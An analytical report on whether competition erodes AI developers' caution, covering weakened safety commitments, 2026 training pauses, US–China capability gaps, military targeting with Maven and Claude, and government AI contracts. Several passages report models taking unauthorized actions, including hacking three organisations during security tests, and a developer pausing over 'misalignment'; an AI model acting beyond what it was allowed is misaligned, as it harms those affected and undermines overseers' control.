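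Both experiments leave out most of what a real developer faces. A participant risked a few pounds over about 20 minutes, with no customers, regulators or worried staff. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas the catastrophe in the economic models hurts everyone. Still, the human experiment shows that people will take a substantial private risk to win, and that when one player is reckless, the other tends to be too.

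### Weaker promises and shorter tests

The best-documented retreat from caution is Anthropic's. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that sets higher levels of safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. Anthropic promised to define level 4 by the time it had a model that needed level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections because its tests suggested that the model might help novices build biological weapons. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company had by then set broad thresholds for level 4 but not the detailed warning-sign tests it originally promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision.

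The larger change came in February 2026, when the third version of the policy dropped a clause requiring Anthropic to pause or delay training if a model's abilities exceeded what the company's safety controls could handle, as Firstpost reported. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) adds that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

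Anthropic's new text explicitly makes caution depend on the position of rivals, which is the most direct evidence in the record that competition makes developers less careful. A company might choose such a rule for selfish reasons, or because it believes that stopping alone would let a less careful developer take the lead. In Gan's model, one careful developer achieves only about a quarter of the safety gain that a common rule would bring. Whatever the motive, competition weakened the commitment. The new text does not show whether Anthropic then tested its models any less.

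The most specific report on testing is the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, in which Cristina Criddle wrote in April 2025 that OpenAI's staff and outside testers had recently had days to assess new models, when they had once had months. People familiar with the testing told her the cause was pressure to release quickly and stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. If so, the shorter tests were not necessarily less careful, though outside testers still need time to look for unexpected dangers. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish the model's safety documentation until about three weeks later.

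OpenAI's "code red" of December 2025 is weaker evidence than its name suggests. After Google's Gemini 3 drew strong reviews, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and to postpone other projects, including advertising. The memo shows how quickly a rival's release can change a developer's priorities. But the postponed projects were commercial, and a company could respond this way without reducing its safety testing.

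### Pauses and delays in 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work. In August, OpenAI paused some work on its newest model, Astra, over concerns about the model's hacking abilities. This may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model for that reason, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI said from the start that it would eventually release Astra.

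Later that month OpenAI also paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, reported that OpenAI's largest run stayed on hold while the company studied what Altman called "various degrees of misalignment". According to OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), the general pause lasted two weeks and the largest run restarted on 28 August. Heath also gives one of the few figures for how much precautions burden a developer. OpenAI's expanded monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the activity it monitored, though the company did not monitor all its internal use.

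Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had slowed down too, a month after revealing that its models had hacked three organisations during security tests. It stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests of them, and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. The company said it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the closed environments in which it tests models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, while product teams stopped developing new features.

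At the end of September, OpenAI halted the rollout of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Halting the rollout probably cost OpenAI more than a short training pause would have, since it had already paid to build the model. OpenAI's public explanation did not give a figure.

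On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining by at least six weeks, the clearest case of a developer slowing down without an accident prompting it. The company moved the start from November to January to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve alignment. Amodei, its CEO, wrote that no security incident or credible concern of one prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

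Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards and limited internal use of another (Sambad English, *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*). *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei said in October that the company had earlier held back Mythos for four months for safety reasons.

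Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the postponed launches "costly delays", but he gave no figure. In August, Heath had thought that a pause like OpenAI's would provoke a strong market reaction if the company were listed. Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than two weeks when it announced its pause, and they rose 15.9 percent that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Share prices move for many reasons in a day, but this rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors punish any developer that slows down.

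The delay also left much of Anthropic's work unaffected, and the company had announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, three weeks earlier. WPXI also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At double the speed, a year's worth of progress takes six months, so a six-week pause offsets only part of the gain.

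### Would the same developers have been more careful without rivals?

These pauses show that restraint is possible under competition, but they are consistent with the weaker and more plausible claim that competition reduces restraint. A developer that paused for six weeks might have paused for six months if it had had no rivals.

Several of the pauses also followed incidents that had already harmed somebody, and even a developer that cared only about profit might stop to fix such a problem. These pauses are weak evidence of how carefully a developer guards against a catastrophe that has never happened. Fortune (2026) reported that one commentator, whom many people believe to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the summer pauses but asked the companies to act "proactively" next time. Anthropic's November delay comes closest to doing so, because the company was responding to a risk rather than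 to an accident of its own, although the delay followed months of public alarm about such accidents.

Developers also faced pressures other than competition, some of which encouraged caution. According to Fortune, some people in the industry credited the summer pauses to the July statement by employees of the leading developers. Anthropic's November announcement came amid mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Competition itself can also encourage some of the caution that competing on speed discourages, because a visible pause may help a developer attract researchers, or customers who fear unreliable systems.

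Developers announce their own pauses and choose how to explain them, while reports of hurried testing usually come from unnamed employees, who may know only part of the process and may have grievances. Counting the cases on each side would therefore prove very little. The February policy change deserves more weight than most of the other evidence because its text is public and refers to competitors. Anthropic's later delay also deserves weight because the company slowed down even though it no longer had any general promise to keep. Together they suggest that competition limits how much restraint a developer will promise in advance but leaves it some freedom to slow down when it feels able to.

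Better experiments could settle part of the question fairly cheaply. Researchers could have some participants develop the technology alone and others race against one rival or several, for prizes of the same expected value. Randomly giving some players a head start would show whether falling behind causes recklessness, because position would no longer depend on earlier choices. A setback that cost every player money would bring the game closer to the danger that the developers describe.

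For real companies, the most useful data would be records of how each model moved from training to release, including the dates of each test, the staff and computing power devoted to it, the problems found, and any decision to release a model despite an unresolved problem. A developer can't fully predict when a rival will launch a new model, so researchers could compare testing just before and just after such launches. If developers repeatedly cut tests short after a rival's launch, competition would be the likely cause. If the tests were shorter only because of automation, they should still catch as many serious faults before release as the longer tests did.

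Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks pacing means giving a developer enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than imposing a fixed delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That is a sensible standard for judging the pauses, and it makes the length of a pause less important than the reason it ended. Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if its safety work is not satisfactory by January. If it wrote down beforehand what "satisfactory" means, and an outsider checked the result, the public could tell whether the company resumed because the work was satisfactory or only because January had come.

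## If one country slows its developers, does a rival country overtake it?

When Anthropic delayed its next model, OpenAI and Google could carry on, so the United States gave up little of its lead over China. A common rule would slow all American developers but could not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba, and its opponents say it would hand the lead to China. In *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, Graylin, a technology executive, sums up their reasoning as the belief that China won't slow down if America does, so America has to go as fast as possible. He calls this "complete BS".

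President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argues American laboratories must keep their advantage to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI.

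Companies have also used the argument against rules that have little to do with speed. In its 2025 proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws, partly because the burden of complying with them could benefit China. On copyright, it argued that if Chinese developers could train on any data while American ones lost fair use, which allows some copying without permission, "the race for AI is effectively over".

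Yet many proposed safety rules require little of companies. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* lists the main ones. The largest companies would publish a safety policy and the document that sets out what their models may not do. They would not retaliate against whistleblowers. They would test whether their models can hack critical infrastructure or create biological weapons, and tell the government if they can. The essay says these rules would be relatively cheap to follow. A company that claims they threaten the American lead would have to show that they would delay its work by months rather than days.

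Influential people in China are no more eager for limits. Gao Wen, who sits on a national committee that advises Beijing on AI strategy, said at a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first and that fears alone do not justify restrictions. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design or change their own goals, according to a Russian report, sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*. So China probably wouldn't choose to slow down just because America did. But Chinese developers might slow down anyway if much of their speed comes from following American work. ChinaTalk tried to estimate that share in a December 2026 analysis.

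### How far behind is China?

ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by six to seven months is based largely on data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one index and measures how long Chinese models take to reach a score that an American model has already reached. The gap averages about seven months, and between 2023 and the start of 2026 it ranged from four to fourteen months.

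Open models, which anyone can download, were four to eight months behind closed ones, according to estimates in the December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so the gap is a rough guide to China's position, but it leaves out closed Chinese models.

The true American lead may be longer than either figure. Epoch dates a model by its public release, but American developers often withhold their best models for months, while there is some evidence that Chinese developers rush theirs out. The ChinaTalk analysis suggests adding two months for this, which would make the lead about nine months, although the headline estimate stays at six to seven.

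The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured, because it grows until a strong Chinese model appears and then shrinks suddenly. According to ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, the Chinese model Kimi K3 alarmed American observers in July 2026, after they had watched the US pull further ahead for months. The gap also varies by area. China is closest in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software by itself. It is much further behind in chips, probably by many years in Bessent's view.

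### What following is worth

To estimate how far behind China would be on its own, ChinaTalk draws on the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. According to IFP, the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad, and past trends suggest that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, reduces that lead by about 6.5 months. Evidence for the effect of distillation is scarce, and IFP calibrated its estimate partly against distillation experiments that DeepSeek ran with its R1 model.

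Distillation can happen on a large scale. In February Anthropic disclosed that Chinese companies had harvested about 16 million exchanges with its models, 13 million of them in a campaign by MiniMax that focused on agentic coding. According to ChinaTalk, a later campaign by Alibaba harvested 151 million exchanges.

Chinese developers have other ways to benefit from American work, so ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", a cycling term for saving energy by riding close behind the leader. They can read the methods American researchers publish and copy efficiency gains that American companies paid to discover. If they wait a few months, they can buy the same training data and practice environments much more cheaply. Spies can steal secrets or a model's weights. Smugglers supply American chips, and foreign data centres rent them out. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that following is worth somewhat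 more than 6.5 months. Its summary figure for an isolated China is 13 to 14 months behind.

American developers are trying to make it harder for rivals to follow them. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for signs that rivals are harvesting the models' outputs as training data. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the harvested data by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some also sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Hiding the reasoning protects code less well than it protects mathematics. When a model edits files and runs tests on a customer's machine, the customer sees each action, and a rival can check that the code works before training on it.

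mtslive's *America First* argues that if Chinese developers depend this heavily on American models, they may be able to keep up with American developers but not overtake them, and that the idea of a capability race is then somewhat misleading.

### Two ways of slowing down

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of American slowdown. In one, the government restricts what goes into development, for example by limiting computing power or the use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects the United States would then lose a chunk of its lead but probably not all of it, because capability grows much more slowly than computing power.

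As a rough check, IFP's 16-fold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so each adds 3.25 months to the lead if all are worth the same. American developers that gave up half their computing power would lose one doubling. The remaining lead depends on how much of it a rival can recover by following. That may always be 6.5 months, or it may be half of whatever the lead is, since a rival has less to learn from a leader that is closer. The table gives the American lead in months under both assumptions.

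| Computing power given up | Lead if China could not follow | Lead if following is worth 6.5 months | Lead if following recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Half | 9.75 | 3.25 | 4.9 |
| Three quarters | 6.5 | 0 | 3.25 |

By this calculation, the United States could give up half its computing power for AI and stay ahead, while giving up three quarters would risk its lead. Lighter precautions would have little effect. If every American developer took on the 20 percent burden of OpenAI's extra monitoring for all its work, the country would lose less than a month.

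The form of a limit on computing power matters as much as its size. A rule that removes a fixed share shortens America's lead once, because the remaining computing power can keep growing. A fixed ceiling shortens the lead further every year. If Chinese computing power doubled annually while America's stayed constant, the lead would disappear after two years if following the leader gains China a constant 6.5 months, and after four if it recovers half the gap.

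In ChinaTalk's other scenario, developers keep building but hold finished models back longer for safety testing. Suppose an American developer finishes a model in January and releases it immediately, and a Chinese developer matches it seven months later, in August. If the American company instead waits until July to release the model, the Chinese company can't copy it before then. It would match the model in February of the next year by copying it, or in February or March by working alone. The gap between the released models is still about seven months, but the gap between what the two companies can build has grown to about 13 months.

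That example favors the United States because it assumes that Chinese developers learn only from released models, when stolen secrets and shared techniques can reach them earlier. They could also keep learning from older American models when the delays began, so for some months their products might look almost as good as the best American products on sale. ChinaTalk expects American developers to lose some revenue during a slowdown, but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese developers.

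### What would reverse the conclusion

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its developers without first reaching an agreement with China. This conclusion depends heavily on chips, because in the arithmetic above, doubling China's computing power shrinks the American lead as much as halving America's does. Export controls could therefore let the United States slow its developers further without losing its lead, while selling advanced chips to China would reduce how much it could slow them.

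The United States has tightened its chip export controls, but Trump has suggested relaxing them later. On 16 November the government announced that companies would need licences to ship American chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using them in data centres there. That week Trump also suggested letting Nvidia sell its Blackwell chips to Chinese buyers once newer designs have overtaken them, perhaps in two or three years, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The new controls have reportedly slowed some Chinese models, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. But they also push China to make its own chips. Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on in-house chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. Brookings' *Are the US and China really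 in an AI “race”?* (2026) finds that Chinese policymakers have an incentive to pursue complete self-reliance in semiconductors.

The answer would also change if the lag were much shorter. If China were really three months behind, halving American computing power could let it catch up. Theft could shorten the lag that much overnight, because a company that steals a model's weights has the model, however fast its owner was working. A slowdown that gives developers time to secure their weights, which was one purpose of Anthropic's delay, may therefore protect the lead better than another month of progress would.

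The hardest case for ChinaTalk's conclusion is AI that speeds up its own development. If American law banned automated research, and American progress continued at its present rate while automation doubled China's, Chinese developers would gain a month every month and close a seven-month lag in seven months. They would also have less need to copy other developers. AI research is mostly software work, and coding is the skill in which China is closest to the United States. A ban on automated research is therefore riskier for one country to adopt alone than a moderate limit on computing power. Without a ban, however, self-improvement could also widen the American lead, because American developers would have far more computing power to run automated researchers.

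### Mutual limits and threatened sabotage

The United States and China could instead agree to slow down together, with each checking that the other complied. Chips are the obvious thing to check, because frontier training needs so many of them. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could then ask the developer for its training records and test whether those records reproduce the snapshots.

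The main objection is that a country could cheat by using chips that inspectors never see. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a congressional hearing in December that he believes smugglers are moving computers containing his company's chips. If the United States can't keep track of its own exports, its inspectors would struggle to count every chip in China. The two countries would also have to agree on what counts as equal. The same cap on both would end America's sixteenfold advantage, while equal percentage cuts would make it permanent. Chinese leaders have spoken out against "new historical injustices" in AI, as mtslive notes, and would probably see equal percentage cuts as one.

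In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state would see a rival's bid for AI dominance as a danger to its own survival and would sabotage it. The state might start with spying, then use cyberattacks to spoil training runs, and finally attack data centres or their power supply. Because each state expects this of the others, the threat of sabotage should deter them all from making such a bid, and so serve some of the purpose of a treaty. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and suggests that the great powers are already in something like it. It recommends that states keep the arrangement stable by making the steps of escalation clear and building data centres away from cities.

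The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in one important respect, because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, while sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. The saboteur must therefore know how close the rival is, but a developer can hide a model for months. A state that waits for certainty may act too late, and one that acts on suspicion may start a war over a harmless training run. Fear of sabotage also gives each side a reason to conceal its projects, which makes the other side's guesses less accurate.

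Such deterrence does not address dangers that both countries create by advancing at the same time. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

### Where the US–China dialogue stands

The American and Chinese governments have so far agreed to talk and to warn each other, but not to slow down. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and promised a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical, but the American one says "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier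 He Lifeng led the first round that month. Both sides later confirmed the next round for 27 November, according to a Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

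Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA found no such commitment in any written statement from the talks, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. In Shenzhen, Trump also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. At the start of December, he was due to meet Xi within days, for the fourth time in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

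Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be about as much as the relationship allows, because China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the incident channel to work, each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. A company that opposes reporting rules because of competition with China is therefore also hindering one of the few things the two governments have agreed to do together.

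## What do governments use advanced AI for, and on what terms do they buy it?

Bessent's assurance that humans will always be involved in military decisions does not specify what they would do. A general could pick targets from a map or approve a list that software has already ranked, and would be involved in either case. Governments now use advanced AI to help choose bombing targets, summarise tips about immigrants and draft letters, and an official usually still makes the final decision. How much that official decides depends on what the model has already done and how much time there is to check it.

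### Military and intelligence work

In July 2025, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, hired four leading AI developers. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each received a contract worth up to $200 million to develop AI that could carry out complex tasks for national security missions, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025). The department did not say which missions. The full $200 million would be about 2 percent of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. The revenue probably mattered less to each company than the chance to win more work from a department with a budget of nearly $1 trillion.

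Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in classified systems in 2024, through contractors, to process secret documents, summarise threat assessments and translate intercepted material, according to court records described in *AI Technology Played a Key Role in U.S. Capture of Nicolás Maduro* (Martinez, 2026). In this kind of work, the model reduces how much an analyst has to read, and the analyst decides what to pass on.

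Much more is public about the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Project Maven began in 2017 to help analysts who were searching drone footage frame by frame, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Google did the early AI work but let its contract lapse after more than 3,000 employees protested.

Maven uses computer-vision models to search images for objects such as missile launchers. It shows the results on a single map with radar signals, intercepted communications and the positions of American units. Maven takes in more than 179 data feeds, the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson said in an interview with GZERO Media (2026).

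*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) dates the later addition of the language model Claude to late 2024. A planner can ask in ordinary English for every missile battery in an area, for example, and get a list ranked by importance. Maven also suggests which unit could strike each target, with which weapon and from which direction. A commander chooses one of the options on the screen. After the strike, the system reviews the damage reports and draws up a new list, all within minutes.

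A language model can't be relied on to correct the vision models' mistakes. If Maven mistakes a lorry for a launcher and the language model receives only the label "launcher", it will rank the lorry as a launcher. Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report, which Air Force Times cites, showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 percent. Those figures predate Claude's addition, and accuracy may have improved since.

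The war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was the system's first use in a large campaign. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that Maven and Claude had by then produced hundreds of possible targets with exact coordinates. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. The Pentagon has since recruited other developers to replace Claude, after a dispute over Anthropic's use restrictions.

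Speed has military value because a late threat warning may be useless. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by an Air Force officer, reports that AI cut the time needed to get such warnings to some American cockpits from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

Faster targeting also leaves less time to check each target. If twenty teams had reviewed the first day's 1,000 targets around the clock, each would have had 29 minutes per target. Planners prepared many targets beforehand, so the actual time may have been longer. Manson says language models raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. At that rate, the twenty teams would have less than six minutes per target.

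In 2024, +972 Magazine reported that Israeli officers had spent about 20 seconds reviewing some of the people in Gaza whom a system called Lavender had marked as targets. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was only a database for cross-checking intelligence.

Maven helps a commander decide what to hit next, but a faster supply of targets does not win a war. According to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, the American commander in the region reportedly told the White House by July that the list of Iranian targets was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking US forces in November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the pace and scale of strikes with victory.

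### Minab and Caracas

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing a Los Angeles Times report, explains that an analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

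Many people immediately blamed AI for the school strike in Iran. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* called that speculation wrong, and officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Bloomberg later reported on a Pentagon inquiry that attributed a larger role to AI. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which relays Bloomberg's report, officials said that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. They also blamed cuts in civilian-protection staff and the order for an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to settle the targets. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

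The Pentagon had still not published the inquiry's findings by 26 November. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that even Bloomberg's account does not establish that an AI system independently chose the school. So the claim that AI caused the strike is unproven. But if Bloomberg's sources are right, people trusted the software to make a check that it did not make. One source said Palantir did not build tools for flagging inconsistent intelligence until after the attack.

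This mistake is possible under current American doctrine. A commander must distinguish military from civilian objects, but target vetting, a separate check on the accuracy of the intelligence, is optional. An officer can therefore approve a target in good faith from a record that nobody has examined for years. It remains unclear whether anyone ordered vetting for the Minab site.

American forces made similar mistakes before they had language models. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) recalls a 2015 strike on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 case of mistaken identity in which a strike killed ten civilians. A fair test of AI would measure whether it changes the number of such errors per strike. The little evidence available is discouraging. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early use of military AI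 in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased when the military introduced it, with no evidence that AI reduced the harm. But Maven may not have caused the increase, because President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Maven began.

We know less about Claude's part in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas on 3 January 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude through Palantir. Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to The Straits Times' *US used Anthropic’s AI model Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, and Anthropic would not say whether Claude had played a part in any specific operation. An appeals court ruling in September mentioned an Anthropic executive's concerns about a contractor's use of Claude in a "sensitive overseas military operation", but did not name the operation.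 Martinez's headline says AI played "a key role" in the capture, but the article says that its function remains undisclosed, so Claude may have planned part of the raid or only translated some messages.

### What the Pentagon contracts contain

Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from a lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract records, many heavily redacted, that the news site obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

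The July 2025 contracts cover much more than access to software. All four developers agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". The Pentagon could give them test data, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, they would brief officials on their models, comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, and forecast the risks of their own future products. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls this last task a conflict of interest. The Pentagon has good reason to ask developers, who know their unreleased models better than anyone else, but it also needs a second opinion from someone who isn't selling AI.

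Later amendments added deliverables that the government has blacked out. The version of OpenAI's contract dated 27 February 2026, which covers classified networks, provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at the commands that run operations. It also has a fully redacted section called "System Oversight". The records for Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government has yet to release their agreements for classified networks, which may include one. By May the Pentagon had signed deals for classified or special networks with seven companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to *Pentagon Signs AI Deals With Google, Amazon, and OpenAI Raising Privacy Fears* (Hashim, 2026).

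OpenAI says its agreement forbids using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions. The Intercept concludes from the wording that the agreement ultimately permits any use the government considers legal. Outsiders can't tell how far OpenAI could enforce its limits because the oversight section is secret. In George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman calls the wider practice "regulation by contract" because such agreements increasingly set the rules for military AI.

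### Refusals and government versions

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a document in which OpenAI was to supply "Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". Accounts differ on whether the document was a draft or a contract.

A refusal is a reply in which a model declines a user's request. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and often add filters that block a request or an answer. For example, the public ChatGPT declines to rank targets for drone strikes. The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines.

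A government has some good reasons to want a lower refusal rate. For example, a public model may refuse to translate an intercepted message about building a bomb because the text resembles a request for bomb-making instructions, even though the intelligence translator using it is trying to prevent an attack. But "minimal" covers every kind of refusal, and the document does not say which kinds of request the Pentagon meant.

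Refusals also happen automatically, even on a classified network that the developer cannot see into. Use restrictions are contract terms, so the developer has to learn of a breach before it can object. A model that rarely refuses can therefore help with something its contract forbids without anyone at the developer knowing. It is unclear how much developers can see. A source told Fox News that Anthropic had visibility into classified use of Claude, but when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether his company's tools had played a part in the Minab strike, he said he did not know.

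Government versions of a model can differ from the public one in where they run, what they are good at, how often they refuse requests and what the contract allows. Anthropic developed versions of Claude for strategic planning and intelligence analysis on classified systems. Its ordinary usage policy forbids weapons design and surveillance, but the company allowed the government to use Claude for weapons design, foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It kept only its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

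OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed the "minimal refusal rates" wording and that the company rejected it. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document containing the wording was the signed contract, but withdrew the confirmation within hours and later said the document was not the final version. A separate record shows that OpenAI agreed on 6 February to an expanded contract with the same version number. The contract of 27 February keeps the heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but the government has redacted the text beneath it. Whether OpenAI agreed to the wording is unproven, and the government could settle the matter by publishing the redacted text.

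### Policing and immigration

Police departments have used language models to draft reports. In 2024 Axon, which makes body cameras, introduced Draft One. The software transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and an OpenAI model turns the transcript into a draft report. The officer fills in the gaps left in the draft, corrects it and signs it.

When police in Heber City, Utah, tested AI software for writing reports, one draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background, according to the local television station Fox 13. An officer would notice that error, but a sentence attributed to the wrong speaker is much easier to miss and may matter more in court. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found in 2025 that Draft One, an AI tool for writing police reports, did not keep its original drafts, so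 a defence lawyer could not tell which words came from the model. The benefit of such tools is also uncertain. A randomised trial with police in Manchester, New Hampshire, by Ian Adams and colleagues (2024) found that AI did not make report writing faster.

In immigration enforcement, the model is used earlier in the process. The Department of Homeland Security's 2025 inventory of its AI uses includes a Palantir tool that summarises and translates tips from the public to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). An investigator decides whether to follow up, perhaps after reading only the summary. If a neighbour wrote "I think he may have overstayed his visa" and the summary leaves out the doubt, the investigator starts with a firmer accusation than the neighbour made.

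ICE also hired Palantir in 2025, for about $30 million, to build ImmigrationOS, a system that helps officers decide whom to pursue for deportation. Joining and sorting records does not require a frontier model, and the public description does not establish that ImmigrationOS uses one to rank cases. The Straits Times notes that federal law enforcement agencies widely use Palantir's platforms, but that does not show that the agencies use Claude.

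### Civil administration

Civil agencies got frontier models almost free at first. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, began announcing agreements with developers. OpenAI offered ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 each for a year, and Google charged 47 cents. Anthropic offered Claude for $1 per user.

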